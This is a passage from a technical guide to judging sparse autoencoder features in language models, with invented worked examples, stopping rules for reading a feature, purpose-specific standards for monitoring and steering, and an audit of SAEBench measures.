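For step 4, a description generated without the examples can serve as a check. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 models to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone, added to the model's activations. In layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, these descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of features that had passed a strict quality filter. In layer 53, agreement was at most 25%. Agreement in an early layer therefore slightly supports a description, but disagreement in a late layer is little reason to doubt it.

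### Three invented features

The three features below are invented, but the numbers are realistic in size. Each starts with a poor description and a detection score near 0.6, so you can't tell them apart by score.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| First description | "Informative text" | "Legal documents" | "Weather and machines" |
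| Detection score | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Hypothesis from 20 examples | None | Words such as "lessee" and "payee" | Fairly quiet sounds |
| Fits among 20 further examples | – | 18 | 11 |
| Best score after redescription | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Related neighbours | None | Not checked | Five |
| Time spent | 45 minutes | 25 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Outcome | Discard | Redescribe, then keep | Study as part of a group |

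Feature A fires about 30,000 times in 10 million tokens, which gives enough examples to judge it. A judge finds the intruder in 9 of 42 trials, or 21%, where guessing gives 20%. With 95% confidence, this rules out a pattern that the judge would recognise in more than about a fifth of trials. Neither the tokens the feature promotes nor the words that follow its firings have a theme, and its neighbours fire independently of it. The researcher discards the feature and records its share of the dictionary's activity.

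Feature B seems to represent legal text because contracts contain many words like "lessee". When tested on near misses, it also fires on "interviewee" in a magazine article, but not on "coffee", "committee" or "recipient". A better description is therefore "nouns ending in -ee for a person on the receiving end of an action". Using this description, the judge correctly classifies 93 of 100 passages that activate the feature and 95 of 100 that don't. The feature fires on 46 of 50 new passages written to fit the description, so its estimated sensitivity is between about 0.81 and 0.98. That is high enough for exploring text, but possibly not for a monitor.

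Feature C is hard to interpret alone, but its five neighbours fire on whispers, ordinary speech, traffic, shouting and explosions, and together the six features seem to cover loudness. A probe for loud versus quiet sounds has an AUC of 0.95 on the raw activation vectors, 0.90 on all six features, 0.68 on the best single feature and 0.60 on six random features with similar firing frequencies. Checking only whether any of the six relevant features fires gives 0.76, so their activation strengths matter. This suggests that the concept is diffuse rather than split.

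The researcher then makes two predictions for new text. Text about moderately loud sounds should give activation vectors between those for quiet and loud sounds, and moving a vector from the quiet end of that range to the loud end should change the model's wording in the same order. If both predictions hold, the researcher can claim that the group represents loudness, but still can't make a separate claim about feature C. If there is no time to run these tests, feature C remains undecided.

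### When another hour stops being worthwhile

Reading a stubborn feature for longer can pay off, but each failed hour makes success less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let p be the chance that the feature has a findable pattern, and q the chance that an hour of reading finds the pattern if there is one. After n failed hours, the chance that a pattern exists is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / (p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p)

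Two sources give a rough value for p when the existing description has failed. Among the features that Kim and colleagues' experts classed as either noisy or badly described, 10–16% were badly described. Meng and colleagues examined 200 random features from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's later collection for Gemma 3. They found no coherent pattern in 155 features, and a pattern with an accurate description in 23. The other 22 had a pattern but no accurate description, which makes them 12% of the 177 features without an accurate description. Both estimates depend on how strict the judges were, and the estimate from Kim and colleagues comes mostly from a classifier, so the agreement may be partly luck.

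As an illustration, take p as 15% and q as 60%. The second value is a guess.

| Hours already spent in vain | Chance that a pattern exists | Chance that the next hour finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.7% |

An hour on a new feature of the same kind has a 9% chance of success, compared with 4% for a second hour on the old one. The second hour is therefore worthwhile only if understanding the old feature would be at least 2.3 times as valuable (9.0 / 4.0), and a third only if it would be about 5.5 times as valuable. A feature that contributes heavily to the behaviour under study could easily meet that standard, but most features won't.

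Whether to move on after a failed hour depends on how good the reading is. If an hour finds only 20% of patterns, the chance of success falls from 3.0% in the first hour to 2.5% in the second, so the failure gives little reason to move on. But both chances are poor, which is a reason to change method. With feature C, for example, no amount of time spent on its own examples would have revealed the other five features.

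### Matching the standard to the purpose

The tests stay the same for every use, but the failures that justify discarding a feature differ.

*Exploring unknown concepts* needs the lowest standard. Peng and colleagues describe a study of which concepts predict engagement with news headlines. The researchers selected features that predicted engagement, described them and treated each description as a hypothesis. Anyone can then label headlines for the concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the feature's values. A feature that misses half of its cases may still suggest a true hypothesis, and a false one will fail the check. Detection and steering have no such later check, so an unreliable feature does direct harm.

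Exploration can also justify leaving out readable features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a toolkit for analysing text collections, uses a language model to remove features whose descriptions concern only generic formatting, grammar or common words. This makes sense when the question is about topics or style. But the model is given only the description, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. For example, it would probably have kept the line-break feature that Neuronpedia described as "function definitions".

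A feature used for *monitoring* needs testing on text unlike the text used to select it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) turned ten features into monitors, and all ten separated the two test conditions perfectly (AUC 1.00) on familiar kinds of text. Reading the model's output scores directly worked just as well. The study therefore also tested the monitors on unfamiliar kinds of text and calculated the expected cost of their errors per 1,000 queries.

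A feature can fail as a monitor for one risk and pass for another with the same error rates, because a miss does more harm for some risks than for others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 queries are harmful and each false alarm does 1 unit of harm. At a high threshold, the monitor misses 10% of harmful queries and raises false alarms on 2% of the others. At a low threshold, it misses 5% and raises false alarms on 10%. If each miss does 100 units of harm, the total is about 120 at the high threshold and 149 at the low one. If each miss does 1,000 units, the totals are about 1,020 and 599.

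A feature used for *steering* needs a measured effect on the model's output. Khan and colleagues began with the 300 features whose firing differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text. They discarded those that shifted the model's output by less than 0.01 when amplified. This left 75 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 113 in Qwen3 8B and all 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. Discarding features that score below 0.01 on Arad and colleagues' output score removes about 60% of features in Gemma 2. Features that fail these tests may still be good detectors.

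The single best feature may not be the right choice for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that features close to a probe's direction steered about as well as those with the highest statistical scores. The paper suggests that these nearby features are pieces of a split concept and that including them improves the selection.

*Tracing circuits* requires precision only in the features that matter for the prompt. Researchers build an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are features or neurons and whose links estimate how much each one contributes to the next. Peng and colleagues mention a model that wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit". A feature for rabbits was already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A feature for animals in general would have been too broad to suggest this.

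Pruning removes most nodes before anyone reads them, because their contributions are small. *ADAG* (2026), which works with neurons, keeps only those whose contribution exceeds a set fraction of the output it is explaining, then groups and describes the ones it kept. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the grouping, which costs 3–6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. At these prices, grouping is practical even for minor features. Pruning can also make the graph less accurate. In *DifFRACT*, it cut the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the links by a factor of 10, but raised the relative error by about 4 percentage points. An unreadable node with a large contribution should stay in the graph without a label, because leaving it out would make the explanation look more complete than it is.

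### Discarding early or late

The main reason to discard doubtful features early is to save time. If nearly half of a dictionary is noisy, as the experts in Kim and colleagues' study judged, studying every doubtful feature at length would take up most of a project with features that have nothing to find. It would also produce false findings, since people who look long enough tend to see patterns that aren't there. A researcher who moves on after 45 minutes can examine more features and keep higher standards for each.

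One objection to a quick rule is that it discards features for unfamiliar concepts first. A feature for a concept nobody has named will fail the description test even if it is clean, and Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are best suited to finding such concepts. A quick rule could also have discarded several types of dense feature, which looked meaningless until Sun and colleagues designed a test for each.

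Discarding features also makes the dictionary look better than it is. Suppose 550 of 1,000 features have a detection score of 0.90 and the other 450 have a score of 0.55. The average is 0.74, but it rises to 0.90 if the researcher drops the 450 and reports only the rest. Published scores can be inflated in the same way, though less severely. Meng and colleagues' figure of 56% applies only to features that passed their filter, and few random features would pass it. The interpretability test that Bolik and colleagues used excludes any feature that has no activity left once its strongest firings have been used as top examples. They gathered extra candidates so that 100 features would remain in each group. This keeps the sample size steady, but readers can't tell how many features were excluded unless someone reports the number.

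Early discarding is still the better policy for most projects, provided that someone checks the discarded features. A second reader can take 50 of them at random and spend longer on each than the first reader did. If none has a pattern, the share of wrongly discarded features is below about 6% with 95% confidence. If five do, about one in ten discarded features is readable, and the researcher should change the rule to discard fewer features or move all the discarded ones to "undecided".

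### What to report

A reader can't judge the surviving features without knowing what happened to the others. The minimum is the number of features at each step, the exact rule for leaving the procedure, and the share of activation that the discarded features carried. If D is the set of discarded features, that share is

(sum of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ over features in D and all tokens) / (sum of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ over all features and all tokens)

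The number of discarded features can mislead on its own. Discarding 40% of features matters little if they carry 3% of the activation, but discarding 5% may leave out half of the activation if those features are dense. The activation share can also mislead, because contributions in opposite directions cancel in the reconstruction but both count towards the share. It therefore helps to report how much the reconstruction error rises when all the discarded features are set to zero together. Undecided features need their own count and share, because combining them with the discarded ones would imply that the researcher had found nothing there.

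The rule for keeping or discarding features should be specific enough for someone else to apply. If a language model made the decision, the rule should include the model's name and full instructions, which *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* provides for its filter. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports that it sampled 150 features and tested 141 of them, all between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. Readers can see from this range that the result doesn't cover the most frequent features.

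### When to discard the whole dictionary

Sometimes the problem is the whole dictionary, and sorting its features one by one wastes effort. To check, a researcher can put 100 randomly chosen features through the first four steps and do the same with 100 features from a random control. If 30 of the real features pass, the share that would pass across the whole dictionary is probably between 21% and 40%. That may be enough for exploration, where a few good features can make the search worthwhile. But if 28 of the control features also pass, the readability of the real features is no reason to think that the dictionary has learned anything from the model.

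Looking for a different autoencoder is also justified if the model performs much worse when it runs on the reconstruction, if most features are dead, or if tests of known concepts keep showing the same fault, such as absorption in most first-letter features. Retraining with the same settings will probably reproduce the fault, so it makes sense to change the width, L0 or type of autoencoder first.

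Choosing the replacement means comparing dictionaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures for this and applied them to more than 200 dictionaries. They warn against merging the measures into one score, because users have different needs and any weighting would be arbitrary. They suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise across the measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a higher figure for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, but they were estimating the number of concepts present, which needn't match a compromise between test scores.

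### Which benchmark differences mean something

David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of this benchmark's quality measures, including a later version of the probing test. Chanin measured noise by scoring the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, the scores of two dictionaries, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The table gives this threshold for a dictionary of 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

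| Measure | What it tests | Smallest reliable difference | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | Whether one or five features identify a concept, over 113 tasks | 0.004 (one), 0.008 (five) | Report |
| RAVEL, combined score | Whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.004 | Report |
| Sparse probing | The same as sae-probes, over 5 datasets | 0.035 (one), 0.012 (five) | Report |
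| Automated interpretability | Whether descriptions predict firing | 0.016 | Report |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether silencing features removes a bias from a probe | 0.031 (10 silenced), 0.086 (500) | Avoid |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether silencing features damages one probe and spares others | 0.083 (50 silenced), 0.039 (500) | Avoid |

A gap of 0.01 is therefore meaningful on sae-probes but not on automated interpretability. Averaging three runs for each dictionary reduces the thresholds by about 40%. The thresholds are only a guide for other dictionaries, where the noise can differ by a factor of two.

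SCR and TPP scores can fall as a dictionary trains, which is a worse problem than noise. Taken at face value, the falling scores would mean that training makes the dictionary worse. Chanin trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them along the way. With 50 or more features silenced, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training in all four. Even with the standard 10 silenced, SCR scores fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

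Tests on artificial data with known concepts also count against SCR and TPP. A perfect dictionary got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 features silenced, better dictionaries tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). At the standard setting, TPP scores were almost unrelated to how well a dictionary matched the true directions. These results weaken earlier evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries, which Karvonen and colleagues found best on five of eight measures, because two of those five were SCR and TPP.

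The recommended measures can miss errors in the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained dictionary, so every feature fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.79 and both probing scores hardly changed, because these tests use only the encoder. The RAVEL score, however, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Anyone who plans to steer with a dictionary should therefore include RAVEL or test the features' effects directly.

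Small improvements are harder to detect than the thresholds suggest, because retraining adds variation that repeated scoring doesn't capture. Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three random starts, and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores: four measures of reconstruction, two sae-probes scores and the combined RAVEL score. On several others, including SCR at its standard setting, the best-scoring design was different for each random start. If two dictionaries differ only slightly on these measures, testing their features on the researcher's own task is a better way to choose between them.
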